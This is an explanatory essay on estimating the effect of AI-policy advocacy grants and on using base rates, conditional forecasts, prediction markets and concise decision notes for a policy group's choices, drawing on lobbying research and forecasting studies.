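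A success rate sets an upper limit on a campaign's effect. A campaign that succeeds 2.5% of the time can't have added more than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success, so a campaign aimed at C is not worth 10 units, whatever his chance was beforehand. This is a quick way to reject a proposal, but only when the stakes are modest. If getting the bill taken up were worth 10,000 units, the half-point effect on C would be worth 50 units.

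The grant may also have a smaller effect than the campaign. If there is an even chance that another funder would pay for the campaign aimed at B, the foundation's money adds only 7.5 points on average. That is below the threshold, unless the other funder would spend the money it saved on something equally good.

### Why past success rates seldom give the effect

Funders often hear about advocacy groups' wins because the groups can count them. But groups also choose their fights, which affects how often they win. An organization that works only on chairmen like A will win 64% of the time, while one that works on chairmen like B will win 45% of the time but change more than seven times as many decisions.

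*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) describes this kind of selection among Washington lobbyists, who prefer to spend their time on issues that have some chance of advancing. How much an organization commits to an issue depends on its chance of winning and on what its rivals do. Selection can also make lobbying look less effective than it is. If a company hires expensive lobbyists only when it is about to lose, they will have a poor record even if they help a good deal.

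Several groups may also claim the same win, so a funder who adds up their reports will count it more than once. For example, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that no single organization was responsible for the 2010 US health care law, which followed decades of work by think tanks, universities, media campaigns and grassroots groups.

Giving each group a fifth of the credit doesn't solve the problem. If the bill needed all five groups to pass, losing any one would have defeated it, but if any one group was enough, losing one would have changed nothing. The funder needs to know what its grant would add to what the others are already doing. Any group that opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws can truthfully report that it was on the winning side of a 99 to 1 Senate vote, even if it influenced no senators.

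Failures also tend to go unrecorded. Suppose advocates run 20 campaigns and win 4. If they write up every win but only 4 of the 16 failures, a reader will find 4 wins in 8 campaigns and conclude that half succeed, when the true rate is 20%. Baumgartner and colleagues reduced this bias by drawing organizations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asking a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had worked on. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. Even this sample leaves out causes so hopeless that nobody was working on them.

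Even a complete record of past campaigns wouldn't show how much they changed outcomes, because it wouldn't include what would have happened without them. Teles and Schmitt compare the campaign for health care reform with the one for a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, plenty of money and allies in business. Health care reform became law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. A funder can't tell from these two results whether either campaign changed its bill's chance of passing by one percentage point or by thirty.

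Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a more systematic way to compare proposals. Funders rate each one on nine conditions, including effective champions and favorable timing. These conditions probably make success more likely. But a bill with a powerful champion and good timing may pass without the grant, so a highly rated campaign could be like the one aimed at A. A funder could correct for this by estimating the chance of success both with and without the grant.

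### Conditional forecasts and markets

A funder could instead ask forecasters what will happen if Congress passes a law and what will happen if it doesn't. The gap between the two answers is often not the effect of the law, because the passage of a law is itself evidence about the world.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. A safety law would cut the risk of a disaster from 10% to 6% in the dangerous world, and from 1% to 0.6% in the safe one. Congress has a 50% chance of passing the law in the dangerous world, where alarming incidents would push it to act, but only a 5% chance in the safe one. (All these figures are invented.)

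An accurate forecaster would then put the risk of a disaster at 4.5% if Congress passes the law and 2.0% if it does not. The law cuts the risk by 40% in both worlds, but these forecasts make it seem to more than double the risk. The forecasts are correct, but they compare a group of mostly dangerous worlds with a group of mostly safe ones. The risk would be 1.7% if Congress were certain to pass the law in either world, and 2.8% if it were certain not to. The expert estimates of epidemic risk with and without safeguards could be misleading in the same way if the experts took the safeguards as a sign that governments had become alarmed.

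Conditional prediction markets have this problem too. In such a market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using these markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices give the probability of an outcome if one observes a decision, which can differ from its probability if one makes that decision.

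Dynomight describes a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other, but also that a president who ordered a no-fly zone was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would reflect both, so nobody could use it to tell the effect of the no-fly zone itself.

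The problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). After a week of trading, the organizers flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads. They refund all bets on the other coin.

A is the better coin to flip, by one point, but a trader should pay more for the contract on B. If other traders find out that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund instead of taking a loss. For the same reason, a policy that might turn out either very well or very badly could look better than a dependable one.

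The argument later moved to Manifold, a prediction market site, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts. Bolton Bailey turned the coin example into a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Traders had priced B far above A until then, as Dynomight predicted, but by the close the prices reflected the real chances.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can be badly biased in such cases, but says the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before the decision. He proposes letting people who know what the decision makers know trade in the market, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he would open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option.

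These remedies seem workable for a company board but are harder to apply to Congress, where members learn from one another until the vote and may not know when it will happen. A trader would also have to believe that nobody involved was withholding relevant information.

Hanson also mentions choosing at random, which would break the link between the decision and the state of the world. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains how this can work without making the choice entirely random. If the organizers always choose the option with the best forecast, forecasters may do better by misreporting what they believe. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the organizers can restore the reward for honesty by adjusting the payments, for example by multiplying the payment by 100 for an option that had a 1% chance. But they must then occasionally carry out an option that looks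 worse. Dynomight warns of the ways to fix conditional markets that "None are free," but still thinks the markets are useful as one piece of evidence.

When a foundation rates several proposals about equally, it could choose by lot which to fund, then compare the funded campaigns with the unfunded ones. The main obstacle is that no funder of AI policy work is likely to have enough similar campaigns. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on B, an increase from 30% to 45%, a funder would need about 160 funded campaigns and 160 unfunded ones.

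### How often lobbying changes policy

Without such experiments, the best evidence comes from following real campaigns. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues. Policy had not changed on 68 of them after two years, and it had still not changed on 58 after four. Between the second and fourth years, the number of issues with significant change rose from 17 to 27, while the number with modest change stayed at 13.

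In a synopsis of the published book, Baumgartner and colleagues describe this as 60% of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy. But the 58 of 98 is a count of issues, not campaigns, and most issues had at least two sides, often with one defending the existing policy. When nothing changed, the defenders got what they wanted. The 60% is therefore a reasonable starting point for an issue on which someone wants a new law, but not a failure rate for lobbying as a whole.

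Money made little difference to who won. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource the researchers measured. According to their synopsis, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Lobbying can affect outcomes even when wealth is a poor predictor of who wins. Suppose each of two sides has a 50% chance of winning when both lobby, but only a 20% chance if it stops while the other continues. The richer side would win about half the time, but each side's lobbying would still raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. Baumgartner and colleagues describe something like this, where a strong push for change draws in powerful opponents. Rich groups also often work alongside poor ones, and every group on a side gets the same result, which further weakens the link between a group's wealth and its success.

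When the researchers compared opposing sides on the same issue, greater resources did help those seeking change over the first two years, but the advantage had almost disappeared after four. With about a hundred cases, the difference between the two periods could be partly due to chance, but money may bring forward changes that would have come anyway. If so, a funder should value the time gained. Having a safety law two years earlier could be worth a great deal if AI is advancing quickly, but very little if the law would rarely apply in those years.

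The president's position mattered more. With other factors at typical values, the researchers estimated a 24% chance of change within two years when the administration was not defending the existing policy, and 6% when it was. This suggests poor odds for a campaign for a federal AI law under President Trump. But 6% is a success rate, which doesn't measure how much a funder's campaign would raise the chance of change. Part of the gap may also arise because presidents defend policies that are already secure.

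Change was also uneven. Of the 40 issues on which policy changed, 27 (68%) saw significant change. An older theory, incrementalism, holds that governments mostly make small adjustments to existing policies. Baumgartner and colleagues think their results better fit a "friction" theory, in which policymakers have too little time for most issues, so existing policies survive even when many people dislike them. Once a problem attracts enough attention to overcome this resistance, policymakers may reconsider the whole policy. In one case, federal regulators cut the permitted sulfur content of gasoline by 90%.

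A campaign may have almost no effect for years and then a large effect for a few months. Suppose a campaign costs 10 units and adds 15 points, each worth 1 unit, if attention turns to AI this year, but adds nothing otherwise. If the chance of that is 20%, funding the campaign at the start of the year adds only 3 points on average, which is worth less than the campaign costs. A foundation that could wait until attention turned to AI would gain 5 units in one year out of five, or 1 unit a year on average. It should therefore pay up to 1 unit a year to keep a group ready to start quickly. Hiring people only after attention has turned to AI may be too late, since lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues had lasted for at least six years.

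### Betting on a few large successes

Some philanthropists respond to this unevenness with *hits-based giving*. They expect most of their grants to fail and hope that a few large successes will make up for the rest. Teles and Schmitt recommend a similar approach they call spread betting, in which a funder supports a wide range of organizations and strategies, judges the grants together over a long period, and doesn't punish failures that a few notable successes outweigh. They point out that rejecting an odd proposal that would have worked is as serious a mistake as funding one that doesn't.

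Policy grants can be worth funding even if most of them fail, so a low success rate alone doesn't justify rejecting them. Suppose each grant costs 10 units and has a 5% chance of causing a policy change worth 1,000 units. The expected benefit is 50 units per grant, five times the cost, even though 95% of the grants achieve nothing.

But a funder could defend almost any record this way. Even if the 5% success rate is right, 20 grants in a row will all fail 36% of the time, so a funder with no successes can say that one is still to come. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt describe a debate over whether and how to evaluate advocacy. They favor trained judgment over scientific method, and would judge an organization by its long-term ability more than by any single campaign. This approach suits politics, where plans seldom last long, but it also makes it harder for an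 outsider to show that the judgment was bad.

But failures do count as evidence, and a funder can work out how much before making any grants. Suppose it starts out thinking its grants are equally likely to work 5% of the time or never, and assume for now that the policy can't change without a grant. After 20 failures, the probability that its grants ever work has fallen to 26%, and the next grant is still worth about 13 units, more than its cost. After 28 failures, the next grant is worth less than 10 units, and the funder should stop unless it has learned something else in the meantime. The objection does apply to a funder who can't name such a number in advance.

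Successes need the same scrutiny. If 5% of these policies would change without any help, a funder who makes 20 grants that have no effect still has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the policies change. A success is good evidence for the strategy only if it was unlikely without the grant.

Grants can also all fail for the same reason, as AI deployments can. Twenty campaigns for federal AI laws may all fail unless a crisis draws attention to AI, so spreading money over them protects a funder less than it seems to. A mix of work on state laws, federal agencies and company practices would probably depend less on any one event.

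### Advocacy or research in AI policy

Funders of AI safety disagree about how much to spend on persuading politicians and how much on working out what the policies should be. Jason Green-Lowe set out the case for persuasion in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington that asked Congress for strong safety laws and closed that year when its funding ran out.

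Green-Lowe estimates that about three people do research on US AI governance for every one who does advocacy, and thinks the ratio should be reversed. He argues that AI companies have bad incentives, and that changing those takes political effort more than new ideas. Good proposals need people to promote them and get them enacted. Some worth passing already exist, such as independent audits and whistleblower protection, but he thinks too few people are available to turn them into bills and press for them.

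Green-Lowe treats most failures as bad luck. In the summer of 2001, for example, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights but dropped it after the attacks of 11 September, so the donors behind it lost their money without having made a bad decision. He says the only reasonable prediction is that a campaign with 30% more money has a better chance of success.

He is right that a low success rate is no argument against a grant. But that doesn't tell us how large the grant's effect would be, and the lobbying study gives little reason to assume that 30% more money achieves much. The study doesn't show that AI advocacy is useless either. According to a review of the book for the Cato Institute, money does at least get a group into the Washington policy process, while the issues of the poor are absent from the agenda. The first few advocates for a neglected cause may therefore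 add more than the hundredth lobbyist for a familiar one. This plausibly applied to AI safety in 2023, but nobody seems to have measured it.

When the stakes are large, even a tiny effect can seem like enough to justify a grant. Green-Lowe values a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths at $1 trillion, counting each life at $1 million. That is an estimate of what a law might be worth, so to value a grant, a funder must multiply it by the grant's effect on the chance that the law passes. A grant that raised that chance by one in a million would be worth $1 million, and one that lowered it by the same amount would do $1 million of harm. With stakes this large, the funder mostly needs to know whether the grant's effect is positive, and then whether another use of the money would have a larger one. Other uses include research into better laws, which the same $1 trillion estimate also supports.

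The doubters worry that clumsy advocacy might tie AI safety to one party or help lock in a bad law, and that a weak group might use up the attention of congressional staff. One critic argued that President Biden's executive order on AI had turned Republicans against a subject on which they had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe answered that Republican opposition was weak, and that advocates could avoid such problems by working with both parties. He also thinks companies will oppose any serious bill whenever it appears, so he sees no benefit in waiting. These are all claims about what would have happened otherwise, and neither side supports them with more than examples.

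The Center for AI Policy's record doesn't show how much its work affected policy. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, but the number of meetings doesn't measure their effect. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, which is better evidence because an edit can be traced to the people who proposed it. But an edit matters only if nobody else would have suggested it and the bill becomes law, which few bills do. A former employee wrote that the staff don't really know what difference they made.

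The closure also doesn't show that advocacy fails. People close to the organization have blamed hiring mistakes and internal disagreements, as well as funders who hold advocacy to a very high standard or are more comfortable with research. A funder might have been right to reject this group but wrong to reject advocacy in general, or the reverse.

Research has an advantage in these arguments that it may not deserve. A research group can show a funder its reports even if no official reads them, so its failures are harder to see than those of an advocate who asks for a law and doesn't get one. If funders ask advocates for evidence that their work had an effect, they should also ask researchers which decisions would have been different without their reports.

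The three-to-one ratio is also an average, and a funder needs to know what the next person hired would add. If good proposals still need to be drafted as bills, that person should be an advocate. If legislators want to act but can't agree on what a law should require, a researcher may be more useful. The answer can change quickly. Now that members of both parties have written AI safety bills, introducing congressional aides to the subject probably adds less than it did when Green-Lowe was writing. Finding terms that both parties would accept on state laws might add more, and that work could require researchers as well as advocates.

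A funder could test some of this cheaply. An advocacy group could choose at random which congressional offices to brief about a bill, then compare how many briefed and unbriefed members sponsor it. With 200 offices in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sponsorship from 10% to 20%. Congress has 535 voting members, so this is feasible, unlike comparing 320 campaigns. Aides talk to one another, which would make the difference harder to detect, and gaining sponsors is far from passing a law. But the test would produce an estimate of an effect, which neither side has now.

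### When the average effect is enough

Sometimes a funder cannot tell its projects apart and has too little at stake in each to investigate. Suppose a foundation can make 100 grants of 1 unit each to local groups that want to brief their state legislators. A trial of similar grants found that each raised the chance of a useful change by an average of 2 percentage points, and such a change is worth 100 units. The foundation should fund all 100 groups, for an expected gain of 200 units at a cost of 100.

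Half of the grants might have an effect of 4 points and the other half none. If the foundation can't tell which are which, the difference doesn't affect its decision. Finding out would save the 50 units it spends on the grants with no effect, so an inquiry is worth making only if it costs less than half a unit per grant.

The figure has to be an average effect. If the foundation knew only that 30% of such grants had preceded a useful change, it would not know whether the grants had caused any of those changes. Each grant's effect also has to be independent of the other grants. If all 100 groups briefed the same committee, the last would add much less than the first, and an average from a trial of ten grants would be too high for a program of a hundred.

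## Reporting an estimate to the person who decides

The director of the policy group decides whether to prepare testimony, and she may have only a minute to read her analyst's note about the chairman. If she learns only that committees take up 5% of bills, she has to work out herself whether 5% is low enough to ignore and whether anything could soon change it.

### A specimen note

Here is a note that gives only the base rate:

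> Over the past ten years, committees took up 5% of the bills sent to them. The chairman is therefore unlikely to take up this one.

A more useful note uses the same invented record of 2,000 bills, with invented dates:

> We should not prepare testimony on the AI bill yet. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance that the chairman takes up the bill is above 10%. We put it at 5%, because committees took up 100 of 2,000 bills over the past ten years. Our advice would change if he publicly promised a vote, as chairmen did for 8% of those bills. The chance is 39% with a promise and 2% without one. He will announce his agenda on 8 March, but we must start by 22 February to be ready for the committee's meeting on 22 March. The sponsor's chief of staff may know the chairman's plans now, and Dana could call her today.

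Both notes lead the director to do nothing for now. But with only the short one, she might first hear of a promise on 8 March, two weeks too late to prepare. The longer note also gives her the threshold, so she can see that the estimate would have to double to change her decision. And because she knows which bills the analyst counted, she can object if they were the wrong ones.

The call is worth making because, by the earlier formula for the value of information, learning for certain whether a promise is coming is worth 2.2 units, or about four days' work if the 10 units for preparing are four weeks. The chief of staff needn't be very reliable. If her word meant even a one-in-four chance of a promise, the estimate would be 0.25 × 39% + 0.75 × 2%, or about 11%, which is just enough to start preparing. But the analyst shouldn't report 39% on her word alone, because that figure comes from public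 promises, which are more embarrassing to break than a private hint.

The analyst is also unsure of the 39%. If chairmen broke more promises than her records show, the true figure could be as low as 14%. She can leave this range out of a short note because both ends are above the threshold. If the low end were 6%, she should include the range, because a promise would no longer be enough to decide whether to prepare.

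### Finding the facts that would change the estimate

In a real case, the analyst has to find the fact that matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's test of a way to find such facts. A conditional tree starts with someone's probability for a distant outcome and branches on events that could happen sooner, with a new probability on each branch. The specimen note contains a tree with a single fork.

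The study concerned human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each person for their probability of extinction, then for events by 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. Each person chose the best event and gave a new probability assuming it had happened, then repeated the process for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

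Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

The institute scores a question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove. Let p be the person's current probability of the outcome, q the chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of the outcome with and without the event. The score is

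[H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)] / H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For the chairman, the entropy is 0.286 bits now and would average 0.214 once the group knew whether he had promised a vote. The promise therefore scores 25%.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). A question about AI killing more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response had the highest average, 6.3%. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess scored 0.00%.

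The popular questions were easy to beat, because users of those sites had not picked them for their bearing on extinction. The researchers had also screened most of the interview questions for high scores. A single forecaster could also change the averages substantially. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, the event accounted for half of this forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, and the question scored 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out that one answer would cut the average for the interview questions on 2030 by about a third.

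McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. Keeping them is sensible when the goal is to find questions worth asking, but it makes the "nine times" figure unreliable.

The institute also calls its score "value of information", but the score, like resolution, doesn't depend on the threshold. The promise would still score 25% if preparing cost 50 units, even though the group should then do nothing whether or not the chairman made the promise. So an analyst can use the score to list candidate facts, but must then check which of them would move the estimate across the threshold.

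A policy group can manage with a much smaller exercise. The analyst might call three people who know the committee and ask what could happen before 22 February to make them much more or less confident. She should let them answer before she mentions promises. She should also ask how likely each event is. The institute's interviewers did not ask this and later wished they had. They also found that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The chairman's sudden resignation would change the estimate, but the note should mention it only if someone has reason to expect it.

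An organization with more money could pay for suggestions. In a contest on 21 policy questions, RAND and Metaculus gave prizes for accuracy and for comments that explained which factors should move a forecast. One person earned $1,600 for 13 such comments, while the most accurate forecaster won $927.

AI systems can suggest facts too, with mixed success so far. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to name, for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, an event within a 30-day window that would shift the odds. They measured how far the market price moved when that event was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the moment that mattered most in hindsight. Models with greater general ability scored higher, so newer ones are probably better at this.

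The wording of a question made a large difference to how much its answer moved the market. One Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests on 25 October moved the market by 0.135 bits. When prosecutors brought charges four days later, the price moved by only 0.002 bits because traders had already absorbed most of the news. For the same reason, the policy group should watch for a promise rather than the formal notice of a committee meeting. The notice is stronger evidence, but it may arrive only a few days before the meeting.

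Early signs can also be weak evidence. GPT-5.4 scored nearly as well as Claude, but its questions helped other forecasters less. Dai and colleagues suspect this is because many of the questions were about announcements and statements of intent instead of concrete actions. A chairman's promise is a statement of intent, so the analyst needs a count of how many chairmen kept such promises.

### The dispute over whether forecasts improve decisions

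A better estimate is useful only if it leads someone to make a better decision, and in 2026 forecasters argued publicly over whether that happens. Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, started the argument with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He says they should be able to name important decisions that improved as a result, just as they can name hens freed from cages and malaria deaths prevented, but he knows of very few. He argues that funders who justify forecasting as a bet on rare large successes must be willing to stop funding it if those successes don't come.

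Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied beneath the post and began by disclosing his position. He has a strong interest in the answer because the institute depends on such grants and he co-wrote the conditional trees study. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and has advised senior US national security officials, but that he can't publish most of the details.

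Rosenberg gives one public example. Participants in the institute's tournament on existential risk expected AI systems to max out most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects were not about progress on those tests. The funder Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg says people told the institute that the tournament had played a part. This is reasonable evidence that forecasts influenced a decision, though it doesn't show that the decision was better as a result. Coefficient Giving also paid for the conditional trees study, under its former name Open Philanthropy, so it is not a disinterested source.

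Rosenberg concedes to critics that he has been disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and that it is still hard to match forecasts about policies to what officials need. He compares his institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the institute or think tanks are worth their cost.

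The director of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice and training, agrees with Abramovitch that funders spent too much on platforms and research. In an essay quoted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, he complains that forecasters spend weeks wording a question and far less time finding out what an organization needs to know. He once advised the UK Treasury, and he reports that senior officials often don't know which risks they should look at. He also warns that a minister's office may return a paper as too technical if it contains a bare percentage. An analyst writing for such an office could keep the specimen's opening advice and the sentence about a promise, and move the figures to a footnote.

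In his experience, forecasting helps most when two people discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. Suppose one of Dana's colleagues puts the chance that the chairman takes up the bill at 5% and another puts it at 35%. The average, 20%, is above the threshold, but the director can't learn from it why they differ. If she asks for their branches, she may find that both accept the 39% and the 2%, but that the second colleague has heard a rumor and thinks a promise is 90% likely. Dana's call could then settle the disagreement. If they disagreed instead about how often chairmen keep promises, the call would not help, and someone should check the records again.

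An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, makes a similar point in a comment on Abramovitch's post. While investigating a grant to a think tank, the employee found that almost everyone saw good forecasts as a side effect of a process that made people ask useful questions and air their disagreements. The employee knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%.

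These people agree, which is some reason to believe them. But they are giving testimony about forecasting, which they sell, fund or practice, and none of them compares decisions made with forecasts to similar decisions made without them. The studies measure earlier steps. Tournaments test accuracy, and the conditional trees study tested how far people expected to change their minds. Dai and colleagues went slightly further by telling three AI forecasters the answers to Claude's questions. This improved their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, but nobody in that experiment had a decision to make. An economics researcher wrote beneath Abramovitch's post that they were planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decision-making, which would be much better evidence than anything either side has offered.

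Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which by one commenter's count granted $15.9 million in 2025. The closure doesn't settle the argument, because other parts of the organization can still make forecasting grants, and Abramovitch expects those grants to continue.

Leicht's 2025 essay *Powerless Predictions* gives a different diagnosis, that predictions about AI are often good but almost nobody turns them into political plans. He says that AI safety advocates in 2023 could have foreseen, for example, that the subject would become more partisan, and should have prepared for it, though this is easier to say in hindsight. His remedy is for each organization to bet on one version of the future and build its alliances and proposals around it, accepting that a wrong bet may leave it almost irrelevant. The specimen note links a prediction to a plan more cautiously, since it sets out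 what the group should do if the chairman makes a promise and what it should do if he doesn't.

The policy group could also gather its own evidence. Before reading each note, the director could write down what she would do, and afterward record whether she had changed her mind. If none of thirty notes changed her decision, the analyst could go back to sending one line with the base rate. If some did, the group could check later whether those changes had turned out well.

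### Checking a note before sending it

A colleague can review a note in a few minutes with these checks.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The note includes an action threshold. | The reader learns that the chance is "low", but not whether it is low enough to do nothing. |
| The analyst chose the reference class before seeing its rate. | The class is oddly narrow, and the analyst can't explain why she passed over broader ones. |
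| Evidence supports each departure from the base rate. | The estimate rises because of "momentum", with no count of bills that had momentum and died. |
| The branches average back to the overall figure. | The overall figure is 5%, but the branches imply 13%. |
| Every detail affects what someone does or helps them check a figure. | The director would act the same way, with the same confidence, if the analyst deleted it. |

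A reviewer can test the choice of reference class by asking for the rates in two or three other obvious classes. If the rates don't all fall on the same side of the threshold, the analyst has to defend her choice. The reviewer can check an adjustment with the tests described earlier, starting with whether the analyst named the evidence in advance.

The branches need some arithmetic. As Dai and colleagues set out, the overall probability must satisfy

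p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀

In the specimen, the branches average 0.08 × 39% + 0.92 × 2%, or 5%, which matches the overall figure. Suppose the analyst had heard the rumor and put the chance of a promise at 30%, but left the overall figure at 5%. The branches would then average 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × 2%, or 13%, which is above the threshold, so her own figures would contradict her advice not to prepare. She should then ask which figure has the best evidence behind it, rather than change one just to make the sum work. If the 30% rests only on the rumor and the 8% on a count of 2,000 bills, she might well go back to 8%.

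Even without p₀, a reviewer can catch some errors, because the overall figure can never be lower than q × p₁. Here q × p₁ is 0.3 × 39%, or about 12%, so an overall figure of 5% is impossible. Many of the highly skilled forecasters in the conditional trees survey broke this rule at first, and the survey prompted them to revise their answers.

Working through the branches may also change the overall estimate. Some months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four events and saw the overall risk of extinction that their answers implied. The average was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey, and two people accounted for most of the rise. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether thinking through the combinations changed the forecasters' minds or whether events since the main survey did.

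The reviewer can find needless detail by crossing out one sentence at a time. The "100 of 2,000" should stay, because it lets the director see how much evidence there is. The chairman's warm speech about AI last autumn should go, unless the analyst has a count showing how well such speeches predict the outcome.
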